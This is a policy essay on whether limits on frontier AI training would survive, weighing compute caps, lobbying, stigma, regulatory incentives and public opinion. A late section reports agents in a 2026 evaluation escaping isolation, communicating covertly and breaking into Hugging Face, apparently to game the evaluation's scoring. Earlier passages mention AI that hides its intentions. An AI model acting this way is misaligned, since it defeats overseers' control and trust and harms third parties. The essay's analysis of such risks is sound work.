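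A cap on the size of training runs might also slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains from better algorithms depend on scale. For models trained with about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with a widely used estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. If this pattern continues, developers who cannot train larger models will benefit less from future discoveries. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the threshold in the example.

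Developers also save computation by training small models to imitate large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training computation. If a worldwide limit held, developers would have no models above it to imitate, so this kind of progress would be slower than it is now.

Heninger's argument works better for a broad pause than for a narrow cap. If companies could still sell existing models, they would keep their researchers and revenue, and they could improve their products only by getting more out of the computation they were allowed. Nvidia did much the same when it designed weaker chips to fit under the 2022 export limits. Matthew Barnett believed that small experiments and openly shared ideas drove most progress in algorithms. If so, that progress would continue without rich laboratories. The Google team that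 invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained it in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips.

The strongest reason to doubt Heninger is that AI can increasingly do the research itself, and it won't leave for another industry. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress kept accelerating even with no additional chips or human researchers. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability, because the data are too poor. But if legal models can find better training methods, a freeze on hiring would do little to protect the threshold. Peter Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He suggests interviewing the relatively few people able to advance the frontier, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

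### The few suppliers of advanced chips

Governments could also use the concentrated supply of advanced chips to prevent dangerous training. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so production is unlikely to spread soon. Peter Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Steven Koonin is much less hopeful in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), arguing that anyone can rent computing power with "a credit card and a cloud account" and that outsiders cannot distinguish a training run from a weather forecast.

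Koonin is describing models much smaller than frontier models. Nobody can quietly rent 29,000 H100s for 100 days with a credit card, but a small company could rent 290. If g is 10, a capability that takes 29,000 H100s to train would take 290 two years later. Controlling the chip supply could make a limit last longer, but governments would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and developers might learn to spread one training run across several of them.

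### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier, which avoids having to choose a FLOP threshold. Their example rule applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They expect spending to change more slowly than the technology and to be easier for legislators to follow. A company also couldn't escape its duties by training a smaller model, and the rules could cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poor protection against algorithm theft. If a company split itself up to stay below $1 billion, courts could treat the parts as one business, as they already do in banking and labour law.

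This would work well for duties such as disclosing risks, but it would not keep a dangerous capability out of the hands of smaller developers. At Matthew Barnett's 2023 price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million. If efficiency rose tenfold a year and chips improved at their recent rate, the same capability would cost about $450,000 two years later, far too little to bring its developer under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread this widely. They doubt that limits on possessing or using such models would work without close cooperation between states, and recommend protecting critical infrastructure instead, probably with help from frontier AI. Relying on frontier AI for protection would give governments another reason to let companies keep building it.

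## Organised opposition and the survival of costly restrictions

Falling costs can weaken a rule even if nobody repeals it, but some very expensive rules have kept most of their force for generations. Rich countries still keep out most of the people who want to move to them, and many prosperous cities still forbid homes that builders want to build. If economic value reliably wore restrictions away, these should have been among the first to go.

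Olson and Becker explained how a small, organised group can defend a rule that harms everyone else more than it helps the group. A rule can also survive when most people would be better off without it, even if they all know this.

### People who cannot tell whether they would gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) traces the survival of costly restrictions to uncertainty about who would gain from lifting them. Its example concerns trade, but it applies equally well to a rule that keeps AI out of offices. A country might have 100 workers, 60 of them in offices. If the government lifted the rule, 20 of the office workers would find better jobs and gain $2,000 a year each, while the other 40 would each lose $2,000. The 40 people who work outside offices would each gain $2,000 a year from cheaper services. Lifting the rule would make 60 of the 100 workers better off and the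 country $40,000 a year richer.

No office worker knows which group they would end up in, though. Each has one chance in three of gaining and two in three of losing, so the expected result is

(1/3 × $2,000) − (2/3 × $2,000) = −$667

All 60 therefore vote to keep the rule. The calculation assumes that they care only about their average outcome and know exactly how many people would win, so neither risk aversion nor poor information explains their vote.

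Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a change that turns out badly for most of them, but they then discover who lost and can reverse it. If they keep the old rule, they don't find out who would have gained or lost, so they vote the same way next time. Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey resisted freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its firmest defenders.

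However, a country can learn from its neighbours. If Canada let AI into its offices and most clerks did well, American clerks could revise their estimates of how they would fare. A worldwide limit on frontier AI would leave no such example to learn from, so this kind of uncertainty should protect a worldwide limit better than a national one.

Ciccone (1998), in a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, pointed out that uncertainty can also help a change last. Once a government has lifted a rule, people move into the work that benefits, and they vote against bringing the rule back even if they would have opposed lifting it. A government that suspended an AI restriction for a year as an experiment might therefore struggle to restore it.

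### Firms that adapt to a rule

Coate and Morris argued in *Policy persistence* (1999) that a firm that has reorganised itself around a rule will pay more to keep it than it would have paid to get it adopted.

A hypothetical firm earns $10 million a year from ordinary software. If the law required independent safety audits of AI systems, the firm could earn $14 million a year as an auditor, but switching in either direction costs $3 million. Before the firm switches, the law is worth $1 million to it over the next year (14 − 3 − 10). After it switches, repeal would mean spending another $3 million to return to software, so the law is worth $7 million (14 + 3 − 10). The difference is always twice the cost of switching.

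Politicians also find the law easier to keep than to introduce. If the audits cost everybody else $9 million a year, introducing the law would waste $8 million, but keeping it would waste only $2 million. The difference arises because repeal would make the firm pay to switch again. A politician who wanted $2 in campaign contributions for every $1 of waste would ask for $16 million to pass the law and $4 million to keep it. The firm would never pay the $16 million, but if a passing scare led to the law's passage, it would pay the $4 million to keep it.

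Coate and Morris stress that their result depends on nobody else lobbying, so it is a poor guide to whether a halt on frontier AI would last. Auditors could probably defend a modest inspection duty that cost developers little, but they could hardly outlobby developers who stood to lose tens of billions of dollars.

The developers are adapting too. A company that has committed to buying years of computing power, as Anthropic has, will fight harder for the freedom to train new models than it would have before signing the contracts. Adaptation therefore helps whichever arrangement comes first to last, which is a reason to pass a restriction before the industry has committed its money.

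### Rulers who fear losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that people who stand to lose political power are a greater obstacle to new technology than people who stand to lose income. A ruling group that expects to stay in power has little reason to block a profitable technology, because it can tax the profits. Politicians who face strong competition won't block it either, since voters would replace them with someone who allowed it. The rulers most likely to block it are those who are fairly secure at present but think the technology might bring them down.

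Acemoglu and Robinson's best example is Russia's railways. Under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, the country built very few, partly because officials feared that railways would help revolutionaries move around. Defeat in the Crimean War then convinced his successor that a backward Russia could not defend itself, and the state began to build railways on a large scale. The officials' fears were reasonable, since industrial workers played a large part in the revolution of 1905.

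Under this theory, American politicians have little reason to block AI, because they face regular elections and a growing economy helps them win. A one-party state has more to fear from a technology that could inform its opponents, but it can also use AI to watch and censor them. Foreign rivalry would weaken any motive to block AI, as it did in Russia. Leaders might behave differently if they believed they could not control an advanced AI system. They would then see it as a threat to their own power, and under the theory rulers will block such a threat even when doing so greatly harms their country.

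### Limits on migration

Estimates of the global cost of migration controls exceed those for almost any other policy. Clemens (2011), in *Economics and Emigration*, reviewed models of the world economy in which abolishing the controls often raises world output by 50–150%. Abolishing all remaining barriers to trade or investment would add a few percent at most.

The models start from the fact that the same worker earns far more in a rich country than in a poor one. Clemens offers a simple version to check whether the totals are plausible:

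1. One billion people live in rich countries and earn $30,000 a year each, while six billion live in poor ones and earn $5,000.
2. Migrants are less productive than local workers, so the first to move gain only 60% of the difference, or $15,000.
3. The gain shrinks as more people move, so the average is $7,500.
4. If half the people in poor countries moved, they would gain about $23 trillion a year, or 38% of world output at the time.

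The weakest part of this calculation is the figure of three billion migrants. Docquier, Machado and Sekkat, in *Efficiency Gains from Liberalizing Labor Mobility*, separated the cost of getting a visa from costs that no government can abolish, such as leaving one's family and learning a language. The published version estimated that around 400 million people want to migrate. Its main estimate of the gain was about 12% of world output, much less than earlier researchers had found.

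The gains might grow over time, as migrants have children and more people find it worthwhile to study. In *The dynamic implications of liberalizing global migration*, Docquier, Delogu and Machado estimated that output per worker would rise by 20% at first and by more than 55% after 50 years. Economists disagree about how migrants affect people in the countries they enter and leave, and about how much of a worker's productivity comes from the place rather than the person.

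Even 12% of world output is a huge amount to forgo every year, and rich countries have forgone it for about a century. But the people who would gain most live abroad and can't vote in the countries that exclude them, a disadvantage AI developers don't have. Immigration controls are also less effective where employers want workers. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million people were living in the United States without full legal permission in 2023, so weak enforcement has eroded a restriction that Congress never repealed.

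### Limits on housing

Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated that limits on housebuilding in America's most productive cities lowered the country's economic growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. Their model covered 220 metropolitan areas and assumed that workers choose where to live by comparing wages with rents. When a productive city builds few homes, its success raises rents instead of drawing in workers, who stay in places where they produce less.

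Bryan Caplan found an arithmetic error that had made Hsieh and Moretti's estimate of the loss too small. Brian Greaney then reported more serious problems in how they had solved their model, and got a far smaller loss after correcting them. The national figure is therefore very uncertain. It is much safer to say that the limits are costly locally, because homes in San Francisco sell for far more than they cost to build.

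In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel explained why homeowners defend these limits fiercely. Most of their wealth is in a single building, they can't insure it against a fall in local prices, and they vote in local elections. Coate and Morris's mechanism also applies. Recent buyers paid prices raised by the scarcity of housing, so lifting the limits would cost them money even though the original beneficiaries sold long ago.

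After about half a century, California has recently made some progress by taking housing decisions away from its cities. In 2025 the state exempted most new housing in built-up areas from environmental review and overruled cities that forbade apartment blocks near major transit stops. A city council answers mainly to people who already live in the city, while the state government has to consider renters and employers from all over California.

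Restrictions on housing and migration have survived even though lifting them would create great value, so great value alone is not enough to remove a restriction. These cases are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the people who would gain most are scattered or have no vote where the decision is made. If a few companies could have collected trillions of dollars from open borders, governments might well have opened them.

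### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry's first big effort to influence American elections went badly. AI super PACs, campaign funds that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The money came from two networks with different aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. This would move decisions away from hostile state legislatures, much as California moved housing decisions away from its cities. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and much of its support comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million,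 according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. When Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, which favoured safeguards, spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

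After that the networks mostly avoided close contests. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election, Sledge found. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on the South Carolina Senate race, with $4.8 million to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

The cryptocurrency industry, whose political success in 2024 Callander had cited as a warning, also did poorly. It spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that most of the two industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

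*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that many of those losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats took control of Congress. Some of them would therefore have lost whatever they thought about AI. The industry can also still lobby the winners. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where a donor can hope for goodwill but hardly affects the result. Even so, legislators who supported the industry because they feared its money now have less reason to support it.

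### Votes against data centres

On the same day, data centres lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The measures covered ten states, and 21 of them were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters in Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities approved outright bans, while Defiance, Sunbury and two more banned only data centres that use over 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory.

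Voters worried mainly about their electricity bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Others complained about water use and noise. Olson would expect people to organise against losses like these because they fall on a few thousand neighbours.

The opposition has also reached state politics. In a poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after demanding a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the state's new senator, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas $3.3 billion.

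Local bans do little to limit frontier AI if a developer can build in the next county. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land, and companies built across the strait in Malaysia instead. Singapore resumed approving selected projects in 2022. Even a 25-megawatt site could run roughly 12,000–17,000 advanced chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier threshold calculation, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six to eight months, and a developer could link several sites to finish sooner.

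If opposition spread far enough, it could slow the whole industry. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, found that by March 2025 opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion. But if computing capacity would otherwise double every year, blocking a fifth of it would set developers back by only about four months. A company short of computing power could also sell less of it to customers and keep training its next model. The shortage would then restrict ordinary use more than the training that safety advocates worry about.

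Companies can also pay to remove many of the objections. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of the electricity its data centres use and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. A town that drops its ban in return for cheaper power gets what it wanted, but the deal does not make frontier AI safer. Opposition of this kind could easily last for years in some places and still be an unreliable way to restrain dangerous systems.

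A statewide or national moratorium would be harder to avoid, and voters angry about their electricity bills could help pass one. But people who fear losing control of AI would want it to last until researchers could show that more capable systems were safe, whereas many of their allies would be satisfied once the power companies had built enough capacity.

### Drivers, dockworkers and lost jobs

Unions have mostly tried to restrict how employers use AI. In 2023 and again in 2024, the Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. New York law already barred commercial driverless taxis when Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow them outside New York City. Drivers' groups objected, and Hochul withdrew the plan the next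 month for lack of support in the legislature.

The drivers in New York had an advantage because they needed only to keep an existing law. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts had a different advantage, because they could close the ports. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. Employers can try to buy the concession back when the contract expires.

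Most workers whose jobs AI threatens are much less organised than drivers or dockworkers. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and few of those are programmers or junior analysts. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study names AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring could explain some of the gap.

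Research that compares occupations gives better evidence of AI's role. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from a large payroll company. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark, but they studied the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than today's agents.

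How people lose work affects whether they resist. The Burning Glass study attributes the missing jobs to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A graduate who doesn't get an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason, and has no colleagues to strike with. Large layoffs would produce angrier and better organised opponents.

Fear of job losses could also spread faster than the losses themselves. If AI threatened most office jobs, many people who would eventually have benefited from it could unite against it, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's example. But they would probably ask for limits on replacing workers. A rule that keeps a person in every truck, for example, makes driverless trucks less profitable but doesn't stop anyone from training a more dangerous model.

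### Limits that AI companies propose themselves

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

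They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. The companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had met the conditions.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. This can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it any better at predicting text. The proposed limit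 thus has the same weakness as a compute threshold, because developers can improve whatever it doesn't measure.

Neither company has yet had to stop at such a limit, so supporting it has required very little sacrifice. The first company to reach the limit would lose the most, since it would have to wait while its competitors caught up. Companies further behind could support the limit without giving up much until they approached it themselves. An agreement might therefore look solid for a year or two and then come under pressure when it began to restrict anyone.

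The two companies' political spending gives some idea of what they would do then. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future don't rule out support for a national limit on superintelligence, but so far they have funded opposition to state rules. Anthropic has funded advocacy for stronger safeguards and accepted losing federal customers rather than drop its limits on military use. A halt to frontier training would cost it far more, because it has already agreed to buy so much computing power.

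Companies are more likely to defend the safeguards than the limit itself. A developer that had already paid for secure facilities and outside inspectors would want the law to make newcomers pay for them too, as Coate and Morris's model predicts. It would also gain from a higher limit as soon as it met the conditions for one, so it would have a strong interest in persuading regulators that its safeguards were good enough.

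## Stigma, blame and the burden of proving safety

Bans on cloning human beings have lasted in dozens of countries since the late 1990s, although no company or union makes money from them. A restriction can survive without a lobby if people would be ashamed to break it and officials are afraid to lift it. It can also survive because nobody can produce the evidence that would justify lifting it.

### Disgrace as a deterrent

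Korzekwa thinks disgrace can restrain a company more than a fine can. If Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with Covid-19 to test its vaccine, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived.

A norm like this makes companies obey a rule, but it doesn't stop them from trying to change it. A utility would cause a scandal by building a reactor without a licence, but not by lobbying for easier licences. Restrictions are safer from repeal when the technology itself is disreputable, because proposing to lift them damages a politician's reputation too.

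Taboos among scientists can depend on very few people. Climate researchers long avoided studying geoengineering. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published a paper that took the idea seriously. Korzekwa notes that the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer, and Harvard researchers abandoned a small one in 2024 after years of protest.

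In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a taboo could hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost anything a human mind can. Films and novels have already taught people to fear such machines, so Miller thought a few shocks could turn that fear into hatred of the industry. He thought the most likely shocks were mass unemployment among professionals, disturbing sexual uses of AI, and killings by people who had hacked AI systems.

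Stigma would then deprive developers of staff, investors and services. Researchers are used to admiration and could easily move to cybersecurity or games, so Miller expected many to leave. Investors would sell their shares, and law firms and banks would refuse to work with developers. Laws would become easier to pass and enforce, because ordinary people would report anyone who broke them.

Miller also gave the example of cannabis, on which restrictions weakened as its stigma faded. Only 12% of Americans favoured legalising it in 1969, but a majority did by 2013. Federal law still prohibited it in 2023, although by then many states were licensing shops to sell it.

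AI developers have so far been able to raise money and recruit staff. In 2025 Meta named its new research group Meta Superintelligence Labs, which suggests that the word was not shameful. Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so the backlash could still come. But one reader pointed out that sexual content had not led governments to ban the internet or video games, and that AGI promises companies far more profit than most stigmatised activities do. Miller replied that the promised benefits are speculative, and that people who saw AI as evil would not believe in them.

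Some people will pay to punish others for using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which 491 participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed an earlier task. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on a language model. They may have seen this reliance as cheating, which is very different from believing that nobody should train a better model.

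### Why regulators prefer to refuse

Officials have their own reasons to keep a restriction. Korzekwa argues that people blame a regulator who approves something harmful, but give little credit for a good approval and seldom notice a mistaken refusal.

Suppose a product would bring $1 billion of benefits if it were safe and do $9 billion of damage if it were not. On average, society gains from approving it if the chance of damage is below 10%. But suppose the official who decides gets credit for 1% of any benefit and blame for 10% of any damage. The official then does better by approving it only if the chance of damage is below about 1.1%. An official who follows these incentives will keep products with a risk between 1.1% and 10% off the market, even though nobody profits from their absence.

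The incentive changes when people can see who is losing out. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which drugs they wanted, and many of them were dying. By 1992 the agency had created quicker routes to approval. Patients who lost out because of a limit on AI models would have no particular drug to demand.

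Korzekwa sees no particular reason to think people would judge AI regulators differently. But fear of blame protects a restriction only if developers need permission. If they can release a model unless an official intervenes, the official has to stop a named company from selling a product the company calls harmless, and doing nothing may feel safer. A president can also blame an AI agency for letting China get ahead, which vaccine regulators are rarely accused of.

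### Nuclear costs and lost learning

A technology that companies are not allowed to build also has little chance to become cheaper. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a fairly steady fraction each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings reduce it to about 11% of its original level.

According to Korzekwa, reactors followed this pattern until about 1970, after which costs rose steeply in the United States and more gently in France. Korzekwa argues that regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and also left builders with fewer plants and small experiments to learn from. High costs then made utilities less interested in reactors, so restrictions on reactors had fewer opponents.

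Korzekwa attributes a tenfold increase in American nuclear construction costs to safety oversight, which probably overstates its effect. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of cost data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and that safety rules explained only part of a later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But safety rules can also raise soft costs, because a rule that changes during construction can leave supervisors and crews waiting for new drawings.

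The same research found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. American companies were finishing dozens of reactors in those years, so a lack of practice can't have caused the original increase. A lack of practice better explains why costs stayed high after construction had almost stopped.

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) blame the slowdown in US reactor construction mostly on the public and regulatory reaction to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They compared the United States with a weighted combination of other countries and estimated that it could have had 200 more reactors. But they acknowledge that 40% of cancellations came before the accident, when projects were running over budget and electricity demand was growing too slowly to justify the planned reactors. Utilities abandoned only three partly built reactors before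 the accident, and 32 between 1980 and 1984. Very high interest rates in the early 1980s would have stopped some of those anyway.

Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that, without the accident, continued research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. That is hard to believe, because France and South Korea kept building reactors and never produced any close to that powerful.

Lost learning would do less to protect a limit on AI, because developers could keep improving and selling their existing models. Korzekwa also doubts that dangerous AI needs wide use to advance.

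### What would count as proof

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. Matthew Barnett expected governments to keep extending a pause, but he assumed a stricter condition for ending it, actual proof of safety. He saw no method that could rule out an AI system hiding its intentions, even from people who examined it closely.

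Ordinary testing cannot supply that kind of proof. If a system completes *n* independent tests without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they need about three million tests without a serious failure. At that rate, a system handling a billion tasks a day could fail a thousand times daily. The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use as in testing, which might not be true of a deceptive system.

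A rule can forbid the research that would show whether it is needed. Korzekwa describes this problem in geoengineering, where opponents object that nobody has shown experiments to be safe but have prevented even the small experiments that could provide evidence. The long American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines had a similar effect. The recombinant DNA guidelines, by contrast, let scientists do many risky experiments in sealed laboratories and learn from the results.

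Governments could do the same for AI by letting a few supervised laboratories train models above the limit. That would produce evidence, but only if the laboratories could contain the models.

Most regulators accept less than proof. American nuclear rules, for example, require "reasonable assurance" that a plant will protect the public. Officials must judge how much evidence is enough, and companies can pressure them as they decide. Restrictions are therefore more likely to erode under a flexible standard than under one that demands strict proof, which makes them more likely to become locked in.

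### The jump at the end of a long pause

Barnett also thought that a long pause could make ending it look dangerous. Training methods and chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap once the limit was gone.

The leap could be large. If each year training became 2.5 times as efficient and chips' performance per dollar grew by 49%, as in the earlier estimates, the same budget would buy about 14 times as much effective training after two years and about 700 times as much after five. A pause would probably slow both trends, but even a much smaller leap could produce systems that nobody had learned to control. Barnett expected governments to hesitate, and each extension of the pause would make the leap larger.

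Everyone could also see from the same gap how much they were giving up, and whoever broke the pause first would get the whole jump. An official who expected blame for a disaster would have a reason to wait, but a general who suspected a rival of running a secret project would have a reason to hurry. Fear of the jump is therefore more likely to preserve a pause that every major power observes than one that a single country has imposed on itself.

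Governments could reduce the danger by raising the limit in stages. Three tenfold increases would more than cover a 700-fold gap, and researchers could study the new models after each one. Developers would need three approvals instead of one, but each would be easier for officials to grant.

### Whether users become supporters

If people come to like AI as they use it, public support for restrictions should fade. Gallup suggested this in 2025, when it found that people with more experience of AI thought better of it.

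American opinion has not followed that path. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026. The share was 33% in the summer of 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*, although the question changed slightly. Only 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected it to be bad. About two-thirds said AI was advancing too fast, and 2% said it was advancing too slowly.

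Young adults use chatbots the most and have become wary of AI the fastest. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026. Among older adults, most of the increase came before 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, which only returned it to about its 2023 level.

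The decline extends beyond the United States. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and finds that the share of respondents who considered AI "not acceptable at all" in various decisions rose from 23% to 30%.

These surveys mostly compare different samples, so they can't show whether a person who starts using AI comes to like it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that frequent users were far more optimistic about AI than people who never used it, but nearly as likely to want more regulation.

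| AI use in the past month | Expect a good effect on the US | Expect a bad effect on the US | Think government has regulated too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| Once to a few times | 14% | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 29% | 63% |

Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. The share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and their expectations of AI barely changed. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points, months before the November ballots. But the interviews were only four months apart, and reported use of AI fell slightly between them, so the panel is a weak test of what happens as use grows.

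Experiments can isolate the effect of using AI, but only over minutes. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to complete three work tasks in July 2023, and randomly encouraged about half of them to use the chatbot. The encouraged group became more positive about AI and less likely to support government limits on its use. They also favoured more generous social policies, perhaps because they expected AI to harm other workers. In an experiment with 220 people, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) found that a short conversation made participants less afraid of the chatbot but no more hopeful about what AI would do for society.

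Longer use at work seems to replace some worries with others. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes a trial of Microsoft's Copilot at a US state transport department. Afterwards, fewer staff worried about accuracy and privacy. Among those whose opinion of the tool had held steady or improved, the share worried about jobs and skills rose from 20% to 43%, although more of them also reported no concerns.

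People can like a tool and still want its makers regulated, as most drivers do with cars. Using AI might gradually weaken support for limits, as the British experiment suggests, but three years of rapid adoption have not produced a majority against them. Wanting more regulation is still much milder than the moral disgust Miller had in mind. The Annenberg surveys also found one large exception to the pessimism about AI. In medical research, 57% of Americans expected it to help and only 16% expected it to do harm, so developers who promise cures would have a receptive audience.

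### The Hugging Face break-in

Memorable accidents can renew support for a restriction. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima years later, but can't tell how much such events change minds and how much they give existing opponents a good example.

An accident can have this effect without doing much physical damage. People living near Three Mile Island received, on average, less radiation from the accident than they would normally get in two days, according to Poberejsky and Gex. But more than 100,000 people fled the area, and television viewers followed the crisis for days.

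AI had a serious accident of its own in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

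A reader of Miller's essay had predicted that public anger would mostly follow the misuse of narrow AI, and so lead to rules that missed the main danger. The break-in is different because the agents escaped their developer's control without a criminal directing them. It also weakens the case for letting supervised laboratories experiment above a limit, since these agents were being tested when they escaped.

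OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16 California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A lawsuit can keep an accident in the news for years and make internal documents public. It also lets a state act without passing a new law. But a settlement could end the case quietly, and a payment from OpenAI would not by itself restrict anyone's next model.

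It is unclear whether the break-in changed public opinion. Pew ran its survey in June, before the break-in, and Annenberg finished its interviews on July 19 and did not ask about it. Hardly anyone outside the companies had to do anything differently that week, so the accident may have alarmed specialists far more than voters.

### A taboo on systems that do not exist yet

Stigma, like other restrictions, probably works best before a technology is widely used. Korzekwa doubts that the kind of taboo that held back geoengineering research would work on AI, because so many scientists have already built careers in the field. A popular product can still become stigmatized. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and smoking has since become rarer and much less acceptable, but this took decades and overwhelming medical evidence.

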